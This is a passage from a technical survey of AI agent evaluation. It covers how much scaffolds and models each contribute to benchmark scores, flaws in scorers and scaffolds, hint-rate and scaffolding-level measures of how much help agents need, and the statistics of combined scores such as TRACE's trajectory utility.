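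The tools also differed: the ReAct agent had a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point difference therefore reflects both the tools and the way the scaffold organises the work. Opus's accuracy differed by only 2.5 points between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. Organisation still mattered for other models. Haiku scored 27.5 points higher with a reviewer, and Gemini scored 10.8 points higher without one.

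Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier questions this was true within the Claude family, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gap was largest for Opus, at 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet. All the models ran with built-in reasoning switched off to save money. A model that can plan in its own reasoning may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

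### Why studies disagree about the scaffold's share

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best scaffold depends on the model. Its 21,730 runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. On a set of web tasks, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small set of coding tasks.

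Studies differ on whether the model or the scaffold affects performance more. In the Exgentic study, described in Rodionov's *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), Bandel and colleagues tested five models and five agent designs on six benchmarks. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of design, although the design still mattered for a given model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved the pass rate by 8.5 to 13.0 points, compared with 2.5 to 5.0 points for changing the model.

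Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the shares from public results on two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. If p is the probability that an agent solves a task, Bulut's model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

where "pair" is the interaction. The table compares Bulut's estimates with the shares that the arithmetic of the two-by-two example gives for the other studies' published scores. In every row, the last column includes some noise.

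| Source | Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Li and colleagues | ALE-CLI (professional work) | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Li and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Starace | GAIA Level 2, errors left out | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Bulut | SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
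| Bulut | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first three rows use the same five models and four scaffolds, so only the tasks differ. On Terminal-Bench 4, scores run from 3% to 60%, mostly because some models can hardly do the tasks. On the other two benchmarks, every score lies between 39% and 67%, so the scaffold can account for a larger share. The choice of models matters for the same reason. The scaffold's share on Terminal-Bench 4 is 11% when the comparison includes only Claude and GPT in two scaffolds, and 2% when it includes all five models and all four scaffolds.

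Much of the disagreement therefore comes from reporting different statistics. A scaffold's share measures its average effect across models, so a scaffold that helps half of them and hurts the other half by the same amount has a share of zero, and its effect is counted in the interaction instead. Starace's 28 points is the largest gap for any single model, which is compatible with a scaffold share of 14%. For someone who has already chosen a model, the sum of the last two columns shows how much the scaffold matters.

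Some studies also divide by a larger total, such as the variation across all individual results. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variation in individual results and the model 0.8%. Both figures are small because most of that variation comes from differences between tasks and from luck. With so few tasks, it is also uncertain whether the scaffold matters more than the model.

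The range of scaffolds compared also matters. Exgentic tested general-purpose scaffolds not adapted to individual benchmarks, whereas Kapoor and colleagues also included specialised ones, which differ more from a general scaffold.

Public leaderboards seldom test the same model in several scaffolds. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 of 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so a good result could come from the model or the scaffold. The scaffold's share seems to be 38% across all 166 runs, but it falls to 14% among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap. The 14% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

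These results suggest that the model usually matters more than the scaffold when the models being compared differ widely in ability, but that the scaffold can matter as much when they are close. Exgentic and the GAIA study therefore don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Price and performance

Scaffolds affect cost as well as accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks at $4.66 per task in the PI scaffold, and 52% at $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness.

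In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to study price and performance together. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch lowers the price as much as roughly two years of progress would.

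They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. The benchmark and the price of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the scaffold to these two improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Price depends a good deal on the model, since the most expensive model in the original leaderboard study costs 150 times as much per word of input as the cheapest. Holding price constant therefore removes part of the model's effect from the comparison. Claude Code, one of the best scaffolds, also ran only with Claude models, so some of its apparent advantage may come from those models.

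Changing the scaffold can change how models rank against each other. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.17 between the models' rankings in two scaffolds. This means that two models have a (1 + 0.17)/2, or about 58%, chance of keeping the same order. On some other benchmarks, such as the scientific programming test SciCode, the order hardly changed.

### When the scaffold makes the decisions

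A scaffold can do so much of a task that the model no longer affects the score. Zhang and colleagues found this in their benchmark, ComtradeBench. The agent has to download many pages of trade records from a simulated service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading totals, then submit a clean list. The original scaffold retried failed requests, requested each page in turn, removed duplicates and submitted the list itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

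The scorer was faulty as well. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's report of its own work, but never compared the records with the true ones. A list of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct list.

The researchers changed the scaffold and the scorer separately, using seven models on one task with five random versions of the data. The table shows the range of the models' average scores.

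| | Original scorer | Comparison with the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold does the work | All 0.987 | All 1.000 |
| Model does the work | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

With full automation, the models' submissions were identical, so no scorer could distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues say that making the models do the work themselves and fixing the scorer are both necessary. The first change was enough to make the models' scores differ, even under the faulty scorer. The better scorer then corrected those scores. The faulty one had given Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for submissions with no correct records, for example, and GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect ones.

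On a wider set of five tasks, average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the task with duplicates, GPT-4o first requested page 0, which does not exist, and failed when it did not try another page number, a weakness that an automatic scaffold would have hidden. In a follow-up of 30 runs, it succeeded in exactly the 14 where it tried another page number.

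Leaving every step to the model can also make a test measure the wrong skill. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the scaffold handled the pages and the final file, but submitted an empty list when it had to write out the records itself. Its score of zero therefore reflects its ability to copy a long list more than its ability to handle errors. For the same reason, the researchers dropped a sixth task that required 750 records, more than any model could submit at once.

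### Doing every step without being able to do the whole

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows that a model able to do every step of a procedure can still be unable to do the whole procedure by itself, even when the steps are trivial.

Their example is finding a path through a network. Suppose an agent has a list of which web pages link to which, and must decide whether someone could get from the city archive to the museum biography by following links. Checking whether one page links directly to another is a simple lookup. A scaffold can solve the whole problem with such lookups:

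1. Start with the archive page and ask the model which pages it links to.
2. Add any new pages to a list of pages to explore, and mark the archive page as done.
3. Take the next page from the list and repeat.
4. Stop when the museum page appears or the list is empty.

This takes at most N² lookups for N pages. The scaffold only needs to store which pages it has reached and which it has explored.

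A model faces a harder problem when it has to answer at once from the complete list of links. A language model processes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions, this limits it to problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, a class called TC⁰. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no amount of training can make a model of fixed depth solve every path-finding problem in a single pass.

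Written reasoning adds no computational power if the model can write only c × log₂ n symbols, where n is the length of the input. With an alphabet of k symbols, the model could write n^(c × log₂ k) different texts, and that number grows slowly enough for a circuit of fixed depth to check all the texts in parallel.

The result does not apply to models that reason at length, such as current reasoning models, because they can keep the list of pages in the text they write. The theorem also concerns all possible inputs, so a model might still solve most of the networks that come up in practice.

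The experiments fit the theory. Gai and colleagues trained small models to imitate the full record of what a scaffolded model did. On competition mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% accuracy when a scaffold combined 85 calls to it. A copy trained to do the same work in one pass levelled off near 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same records matched the scaffold. On an arithmetic task with 20 steps, a small model matched the scaffold once it learned to write out 19 of the steps.

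The smaller models may have been able to represent the procedure but failed to learn it, and these experiments can't rule that out. The researchers varied the amount and type of training and the gap remained, which makes poor training a less likely explanation.

### Is a bare model a fair measure of competence?

If a model can execute every step of a search but needs software to keep track of its place, testing it without that software will understate what it can do. Most agent tasks can't be tested on a model alone. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that a model by itself doesn't determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or where it stores its progress. Without a search tool, for example, the bridge agent can only guess from memory.

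In practice, "bare" means a minimal scaffold, which is still not neutral. PI is minimal, but details such as the missing time limit gave GPT an advantage over Claude. This may not matter much when comparing a wide range of models. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models from their results in other scaffolds, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2, a fixed reference scaffold. A single reference scaffold is therefore adequate for telling strong models from weak ones, but poor for ranking models that are close in ability.

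Zhang and colleagues propose a useful test of fairness: the model must make the decisions the score is meant to measure. For example, the scaffold must not retry failed requests in a benchmark of error recovery, but automatic reloading is harmless in a benchmark of historical research.

A scaffold can raise an agent's score by carrying out steps that the agent's instructions already describe. Rodionov tested a general agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where it scored below an agent built for those games. The general agent's instructions already explained the convention for restarting a lost game, but having a script carry out the restarts closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the two agents' scores. The script added no information about the games. The agent may have applied the convention unreliably on its own, or the scripted restarts may have changed how much computing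 it used. Rodionov's experiments can't separate these explanations.

A fair evaluation would report the score with the script, which shows what the system can achieve, and the score without it, which shows how well the model manages its own work. Gundlach and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for leaderboards. An evaluator who wants to predict performance in use should fix the scaffold people will run, while one who wants to find the limits of a model's ability should try several and take the best result.

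A scaffold can also contain answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for τ-bench included real test cases among the examples in its prompt, and they discarded its results. A high score with such a scaffold is weak evidence of the model's competence, because the scaffold supplies guidance.

### Is the gap narrowing on coding benchmarks?

Early coding agents' scores depended heavily on their scaffolds. Starace cites a 2025 estimate by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a basic scaffold and 62.2% with a more elaborate one.

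Recent differences between scaffolds on the same benchmark are much smaller. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source scaffold OpenCode. They also repeated runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. The table shows pass rates in percent on 445 SWE-bench tasks, or 391 for Claude Opus 5.5. Where a cell has two figures, the second is from a repeat run.

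| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1 | 82.7, 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1 | 82.7, 80.9 | 79.3 | 71.5, 70.3 |
| OpenCode | 93.4 | 82.9, 84.3 | 70.1 | 66.6 |

Liu and Han compared pairs of scaffolds running the same model, and in eight of the twelve comparisons they could rule out a score gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code, a full commercial product, differed by only 0.2 points from mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool. On a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the result of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

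Two exceptions stand out. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a reply reached the length limit. On the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Costs varied more than scores. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much.

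Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect. Claude Opus 5.5 solves more than 93% of the larger task set in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little. But on the 45 hardest tasks, where there was more room for a difference, it still solved between 36 and 38 in all three scaffolds. The scaffolds have also matured. Pimpale and colleagues compared a basic setup with a carefully tuned one, whereas Liu and Han compared three finished products, so some of the change since 2025 comes from the choice of scaffolds to compare.

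The gap between scaffolds remains wide on harder coding work. Claude Opus 5, a recent model, solved 57% of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in OpenHands and 30% in PI. No study has measured a trend directly by following the same kinds of scaffold across several generations of models. Current evidence supports the narrower claim that established scaffolds now perform about equally on SWE-bench Verified with most models.

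## How is independent competence measured by the help an agent needs?

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky distinguished what a learner can do alone from what they can do with guidance. Evaluators have applied this idea to AI by giving an agent more and more guidance on a task until it succeeds, and recording how much it needed.

### Two definitions and one task

Chen and colleagues, whose minimum hint rate appeared at the start, define it with a reference solution. Let h(λ) be the first part of that solution, where λ is the share shown, from 0 to 1. The minimum hint rate is

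λ_min = the smallest λ at which the agent's expected success rate, given h(λ), is at least θ

Chen and colleagues set θ to 0.9 and use ten runs, so the agent has to succeed at least nine times.

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure for reasoning problems that need no tools. A teacher model splits a question into K sub-tasks, answers each one, and writes K − 1 new versions of the question. The first version states the answer to the first sub-task, the second states the first two answers, and so on. No version states the answer to the last sub-task, because that is the final answer. The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the number of answers revealed in the first version that the tested model solves. It is 0 if the tested model needs no help and −1 if it fails every version.

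Suppose a longer version of the bridge task asks who was younger when their bridge opened, the designer of the Kessel Bridge or the designer of the Orlin Bridge. The reference solution has ten steps. Five establish that Ada Lorne was 42, four establish the other designer's age, and the last compares the two ages.

| Steps shown | Successes in ten runs | Result of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Wrong |
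| 1 | 3 | Wrong |
| 2 | 6 | Wrong |
| 3 | 7 | Right |
| 4 | 9 | Right |

The minimum hint rate is 4/10, or 0.4. In step 4, the reference solution opens the right Lorne's biography, so the agent can no longer confuse the engineer with the painter. The minimum scaffolding level is 3, because STaD stops at the first right answer and doesn't test whether the model would get it again.

### Hint rates on tasks that agents almost never solve

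Pass rates do little to distinguish agents when nearly every agent fails. Chen and colleagues set aside 50 especially hard research tasks, on which three agents had almost the same pass rate but different hint rates. The last column gives the three agents' pass rates on a separate set of 500 easier tasks.

| Agent | Pass rate, hard tasks | Average minimum hint rate | Pass rate, easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
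| AgentFounder-30B | 4% | 0.22 | 60.1% |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 2% | 0.28 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 4% | 0.35 | 65.8% |

The agents had only two, one and two successes on the hard tasks, too few to rank them by pass rate. Their hint rates can rank them, although some of the gaps may be due to chance. If the rates varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of 0.05. The gap between first and last place would then be convincing, but not the gap between first and second.

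The table also shows that an agent that fails 96% of the tasks on its own can reach 90% reliability after seeing less than a quarter of the solution. Either most of the difficulty is in the first steps, such as finding the right lead, or the first part of the solution reveals more than its length suggests.

The ranking by hint rate is the exact reverse of the ranking on the easier tasks. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that AgentFounder's reasoning is sounder than that of the much larger DeepSeek model. They list the same three hint rates for the easier tasks, probably carried over from the hard ones, so there is no independent measurement to confirm it.

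### Equal scores, different gaps

An and colleagues tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic, hard mathematics, and questions about dates and times. They kept a problem only if the teacher model could solve every version of it.

On the date and time questions, Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B had nearly the same accuracy (31.8% and 32.5%) but needed help in different places. The table covers two common types of question, one about finding meeting slots in people's calendars and one about converting and adding lengths of time.

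| Question type | Model | Solved alone | Solved with help | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting slots (65 questions) | Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| Meeting slots (65 questions) | Granite-3.3-8B | 11% | 82% | 8% |
| Lengths of time (61 questions) | Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Lengths of time (61 questions) | Granite-3.3-8B | 21% | 79% | 0% |

A developer could use this to decide what to train. Help with one skill was often not enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, revealing the overlap between two calendars led to success in 22% of cases, and also revealing the possible meeting slots raised the success rate to 44%.

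The shares in the table are more useful than the average level of help, which the paper also reports. Qwen2.5-7B's average on questions about lengths of time is 1.45 out of a possible 4, yet it solved 67% of those questions alone. If the questions it solved alone counted as zeros, the average could not exceed 1.31, so the average must leave them out. A model that needs help on a few hard questions can therefore look worse than one that needs a little help on all of them.

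### Does the hint contain the answer?

An and colleagues use the example of an arithmetic problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. An agent given the hint that nine eggs are left to sell only has to double nine.

An and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of leak on the date and time questions. For each of three models, they took more than 500 questions that the model had failed alone but solved with help, and replaced the revealed values with placeholders such as "[VALUE]". Accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 11.8%. They conclude that the benefit of help is distinct from information leakage.

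The 100% score is guaranteed because the test included only questions that the model had solved with help. The fall to 12% without the values shows that they matter, and that rewording the question doesn't explain most of the gain. But removing the values removes both legitimate help and any leaked answers, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

Another of their experiments suggests that the later versions leak the answer. A strong model received the earlier sub-tasks and their answers but not the original question. It still found the final answer 87.5% of the time on grade-school arithmetic and more than 99% on the other two sets. A more direct check would be to give the model under test the hint without the question. If that model answers correctly, the hint contains enough information to reach the answer without the question.

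The placeholder result also suggests that extra attempts inflate the success rates. Rewording alone turned about 12% of failures into successes, and a model gets several reworded versions of each question. If four attempts were independent and each succeeded 11.8% of the time, about 40% of failures would become successes without any information from the hints. The real figure is probably lower because the versions resemble one another, but some problems counted as "solvable with help" only needed another try.

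*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reduces answer leakage by editing the reference solutions. A model rewrites each one to stop before the final answer, and a text search checks that the answer doesn't appear. This prevents copying, but a solution can still stop one subtraction short of the answer, as one ending with "Lorne was born in 1889 and the bridge opened in 1931" would.

### Hints that say what to do

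Other experiments give the agent advice instead of a partial solution, so it still has to do the work itself. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a trainee in a simulated company. One task was to choose advertising channels that would reach the most people within a budget, using maps of where those people live. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent passed.

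| | Agent works out the population figures | Agent receives the correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses the algorithm** | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Hint names the right algorithm** | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The agent scored 0.31 without hints, 0.62 with only the correct population figures, 0.85 with only the hint about the algorithm, and 1.00 with both. How much a hint raises the score depends on what the agent already has. The correct figures add 0.31 by themselves and 0.15 once the agent knows the algorithm. If the target were 0.8, an evaluator who offered the figures first would conclude that the agent needs two hints, while one who began with the algorithm would conclude that it needs one. The target also matters, because a target of 0.8 would accept the run that scored 0.85, in which the agent still used its own wrong population figures and produced a wrong advertising plan.

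In a second task, planning a staff outing, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.72 when the agent received the valid dates and the data files. Two more hints, including one that set out the full strategy, did not change the score. The remaining errors were in calculating distances and scores, which advice about strategy can't fix.

Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, show how much a hint's effect depends on who it was written for. They had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo by chat, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible. The attempt produced two lamps. They then turned the record of that attempt into a simulation and ran it with and without a one-page note from a "previous project manager". The note lists where to buy parts, who can wire them, and mistakes to avoid.

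| Average lamps delivered | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Sol looks far more capable than Opus when judged by the help it needs, because with a one-page note it delivers more than the nine lamps that the designers' own plan does. But Opus does as well as Sol or slightly better when each works alone. Ahmed and Khalil wrote the note around Sol's mistakes and revised it using Sol's runs, and they warn that it may help Sol more than other agents. Opus's usual problem was buying too few lamp stands. They mention in the note that stands are scarce, but not which other districts sell them.

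Chance also affects these results. Sol ran once in each of five versions of the simulated city, and Opus ran three times in each. In its first round, Opus averaged 1.6 lamps both with and without the note. Its overall gain from the note was 2.4 lamps, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.4. The two agents also ran in different scaffolds, and a different scaffold alone can change a score.

### Whose solution is the reference?

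A hint taken from a reference solution also favours agents that would have solved the task the same way. For example, an agent that would have started with a museum's list of local engineers gains little from a hint that starts by searching the city archive, and may have to abandon a good plan to continue the one it was shown.

This could explain part of the ranking by hint rate. Chen and colleagues built their tasks partly with methods for generating training data from the WebSailor-V2 and AgentFounder projects, whose two agents have the lower hint rates. Their training may have taught these agents to search the way the reference solutions do. *Hinted Scaling Laws* partly addresses this problem by collecting ten reference solutions for each problem and using one in each run, though the ten come from one model and may still share a style.

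The share of a solution is also an arbitrary unit, because it depends on how many steps the author wrote. If the ten-step bridge solution had ten extra checks at the end, the same four steps of help would count as 0.2 instead of 0.4. Hint rates can therefore be compared between agents on the same reference solutions, but not between benchmarks.

### When more help doesn't help

Both minimum measures assume that an agent that succeeds with some help will also succeed with more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) tested this by showing a model longer and longer openings of another model's reasoning. For 68% to 75% of problems, a longer opening sometimes turned success into failure, and the paper suggests that extra reasoning can distract the model. In the bridge task, a reference solution that visits the painter's encyclopedia entry before finding the engineer could have this effect, because an agent that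 sees only the first part might use the painter's birth year.

Part of the fluctuation is probably chance. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) shows this kind of variation on puzzles that people posted online, some with hints from the person who set them. Removing the hints from 40 puzzles lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5, with nearly all of the loss on puzzles that had two or more hints. The other 215 puzzles had no hints, so their prompts were identical in the runs with and without hints. Overall accuracy on them changed by at most 1.4 points, but about a tenth of the individual verdicts changed by chance, with 9 to 13 puzzles going from right to wrong and a similar number going the other way.

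The minimum share of the solution an agent needs is calculated from individual pass or fail results. If an agent passes with 30% of the solution, fails with 40% and passes again with 50%, its minimum is 0.3, even if the pass at 30% was lucky. Reporting the success rate at every level would show the reader this inconsistency.

### Nine successes in ten

Ten runs per level leave a wide margin of error. An agent with a true success rate of p succeeds in at least nine of ten runs with probability 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰. An agent with a true rate of 0.8 should miss the threshold but has a 38% chance of meeting it, while one with a true rate of 0.9 should meet it but has only a 74% chance of doing so.

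The table applies this to the ten-step task. It assumes that an evaluator first gives the agent no help, then adds one step at a time and stops at the first level where the agent succeeds nine times. The true minimum is four steps, or 0.4.

| Steps shown | True success rate | Chance of at least nine successes | Chance that the evaluator stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 38% | 36% |
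| 4 | 0.90 | 74% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 91% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.99 | Over 99% | 1% |

The evaluator's estimate of the minimum is too low in about 40% of cases and too high in about 16%, and it averages 0.37. Averaging over 50 tasks like this one would cancel most of the random error, leaving a standard error of about 0.01. The downward bias would remain, because every level below the true minimum gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

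The bias varies between agents. Suppose a second agent also has a true minimum of 0.4, but its success rate is 0.8 with one, two or three steps. It has three chances to pass too early, each with a probability of 38%, so its estimate is too low about 76% of the time. Two agents that need the same help can therefore get different hint rates because one improves gradually and the other suddenly.

More runs make the test more reliable, but only for agents whose true success rate is not close to the threshold. With 100 runs and a requirement of 90 successes, an agent with a true rate of 0.8 passes less than 1% of the time, but one with a true rate of exactly 0.9 passes only 58% of the time. Fitting a curve to the success rates at all levels and finding where it crosses 0.9 would make better use of the same runs.

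STaD's single run has the same problem. The models always choose the most likely next word, so repeating a test gives the same result but doesn't show how close that result was. A small change in wording could still reverse it.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

An agent can need help because it doesn't know what to do or because it can't do it, and a single hint rate doesn't distinguish these causes. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates them using 60 research projects in 11 sciences. The data, goal and scoring stay the same while the instructions become less detailed. For a task about a physical system that changes over time, the fullest version gives the governing equation and each step of the numerical solution. The next names only the type of equation and suitable techniques. The third gives the data and the goal, and the fourth adds irrelevant information.

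| Guidance | Average score of 18 systems | Best system | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 4.4 million |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 6.9 million |
| Neither | 26.6 | 51.6 | 5.4 million |
| Neither, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 | 5.7 million |

Scores fall by about 22 points when agents are not given the procedure, and by only 2.5 more when they are not given the method either. The second drop is fairly consistent, since 15 of the 18 systems scored lower without the method. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting in the Codex scaffold, scored two points higher without it, which is within the variation between its runs. Naming the method made the work more expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agents were tied to a prescribed approach and still had to work out its details.

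They conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, rather than choosing the method. The scores are consistent with this, but naming the method could also add little because the agents would have chosen it anyway. Checking which methods they chose without being told would settle this. Some of the 22 points may also reflect parameter choices rather than ability, since the full procedure includes these choices and an agent that makes different but reasonable ones may produce results further from the reference. The average system loses 49 points even with complete instructions, so carrying out a known procedure is still the largest single source of failure.

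*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern in a task whose mechanics agents handle well. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, had ten attempts to choose the best 10,000 training examples for an image-and-text model from a pool of 665,000. The score is the trained model's average on eight benchmarks. Random selection gives 31.9, and training on the whole pool gives 37.1. Each row covers three sessions.

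| Guidance | Average score | Best score | Attempts that tried a new kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Must justify each attempt with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Must adapt a published method each time | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

More guidance did not steadily raise the score, and requiring evidence lowered it. The three sessions behind the highest average varied so much that its lead over the average for the lowest level of guidance could be due to chance. The agents ran the process reliably, with fewer than 10 crashes in over 500 attempts across the study, but they seldom looked for a different method. Once something worked, they adjusted the proportions of data from each source, and optional reading changed their plans more than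 their code. When the instructions required agents to adapt a published method, the agent in one session combined two ideas and achieved the best result in the table. That result also beat a published selection method that used ten times as much data.

In both studies, telling an agent about a method had little effect. Agents in *ASI-Bench* gained a great deal from instructions detailed enough to follow, and agents in the data-selection task explored more only when they had to implement what they read. An evaluator would learn little from either average alone about whether an agent can discover methods. The record of what the agent tried is more informative, although Claude Opus 4.7 both powered the agent and assigned the labels in the last column.

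The form of the help also limits what a score can mean. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) adapts *ASI-Bench* to let the agent consult a simulated researcher who knows the recommended method, and warns that the result does not measure autonomous performance. This setup is closer to how people work with agents, and it tests whether the agent knows when to ask for help, which fixed hints do not.

The help a model needs can also change while the task stays the same. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) took successful runs in which an agent had followed written procedures, deleted the procedures from the record and trained models on what was left. When the trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 worked without the procedures, a judge model rated its work 43% higher than the untrained version's. A developer who trained an agent on a benchmark's reference solutions in this way could lower its hint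 rate on those tasks without making it more independent on new ones.

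## Can step quality, grounding and independence be combined in one score?

A developer comparing agents may find that one has the best pass rate, another the best grounding and a third the lowest hint rate. A combined score gives a single ranking, but someone has to decide how far strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. The fullest attempt for research agents is TRACE, the framework in which Chen and colleagues define the minimum hint rate. It gives each run a "trajectory utility":

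U = A × √(E × C)

In TRACE's utility score, A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, E is the efficiency of the process, and C is its "cognitive quality", which includes grounding. The general formula lets an evaluator weight E and C differently, but Chen and colleagues weight them equally. They leave independence out of the score and report it separately as the hint rate, because the hint rate describes how much help an agent needs over many runs, whereas the utility describes a single run.

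### Efficiency, grounding and recovery

Efficiency sets a small bonus for long runs against the cost of the agent's actions:

E = (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln K)

T is the number of actions and K is their total cost. A text encoder turns each action's result and the reference answer into vectors, and a result brings information gain only if it is more similar to the reference answer than every earlier result was. If an action and the one before it both bring no gain, the action's cost rises by up to 50%, with the largest increase when the two results are nearly identical.

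Cognitive quality is the plain average of two scores:

- Grounding: G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N), the geometric mean over the N claims in the final answer, where pᵢ is a model's estimate of the probability that the cited evidence entails claim i.
- Recovery: R = exp(−0.1 × D), where D is the average number of steps between meeting an "information trap" (plausible but misleading material) and the next information gain.

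In the original six-step bridge run, the agent opens the painter's entry before it finds the engineer's biography. If every action has a base penalty of 1, steps 3 and 4 bring no gain, and their results have a similarity of 0.6, then the penalty for step 4 is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, and the total for the run is 6.3.

| Part | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | (1 + 0.05 ln 6) / (1 + ln 6.3) | 0.384 |
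| Grounding | Three claims at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 | 0.949 |
| Recovery | One step from the painter's entry to the next gain | 0.905 |
| Cognitive quality | (0.949 + 0.905) / 2 | 0.927 |
| Utility | √(0.384 × 0.927) | 0.60 |

The low efficiency comes mostly from the assumed cost of 1 per action. Ten actions at that cost, without surcharges, would have an efficiency of only 0.34, yet the nine agents that Chen and colleagues compare on their main set of 500 tasks have average efficiencies between 0.68 and 0.90. Those agents' actions must have cost much less, but Chen and colleagues don't state the costs. At 0.2 per action, the bridge run has an efficiency of 0.89 and a utility of 0.91. At 0.1, its efficiency is 2.03 and its utility 1.37, which is above the scale's maximum. A three-action run at that cost would have a negative efficiency, and its utility would be undefined because a negative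 number has no real square root.

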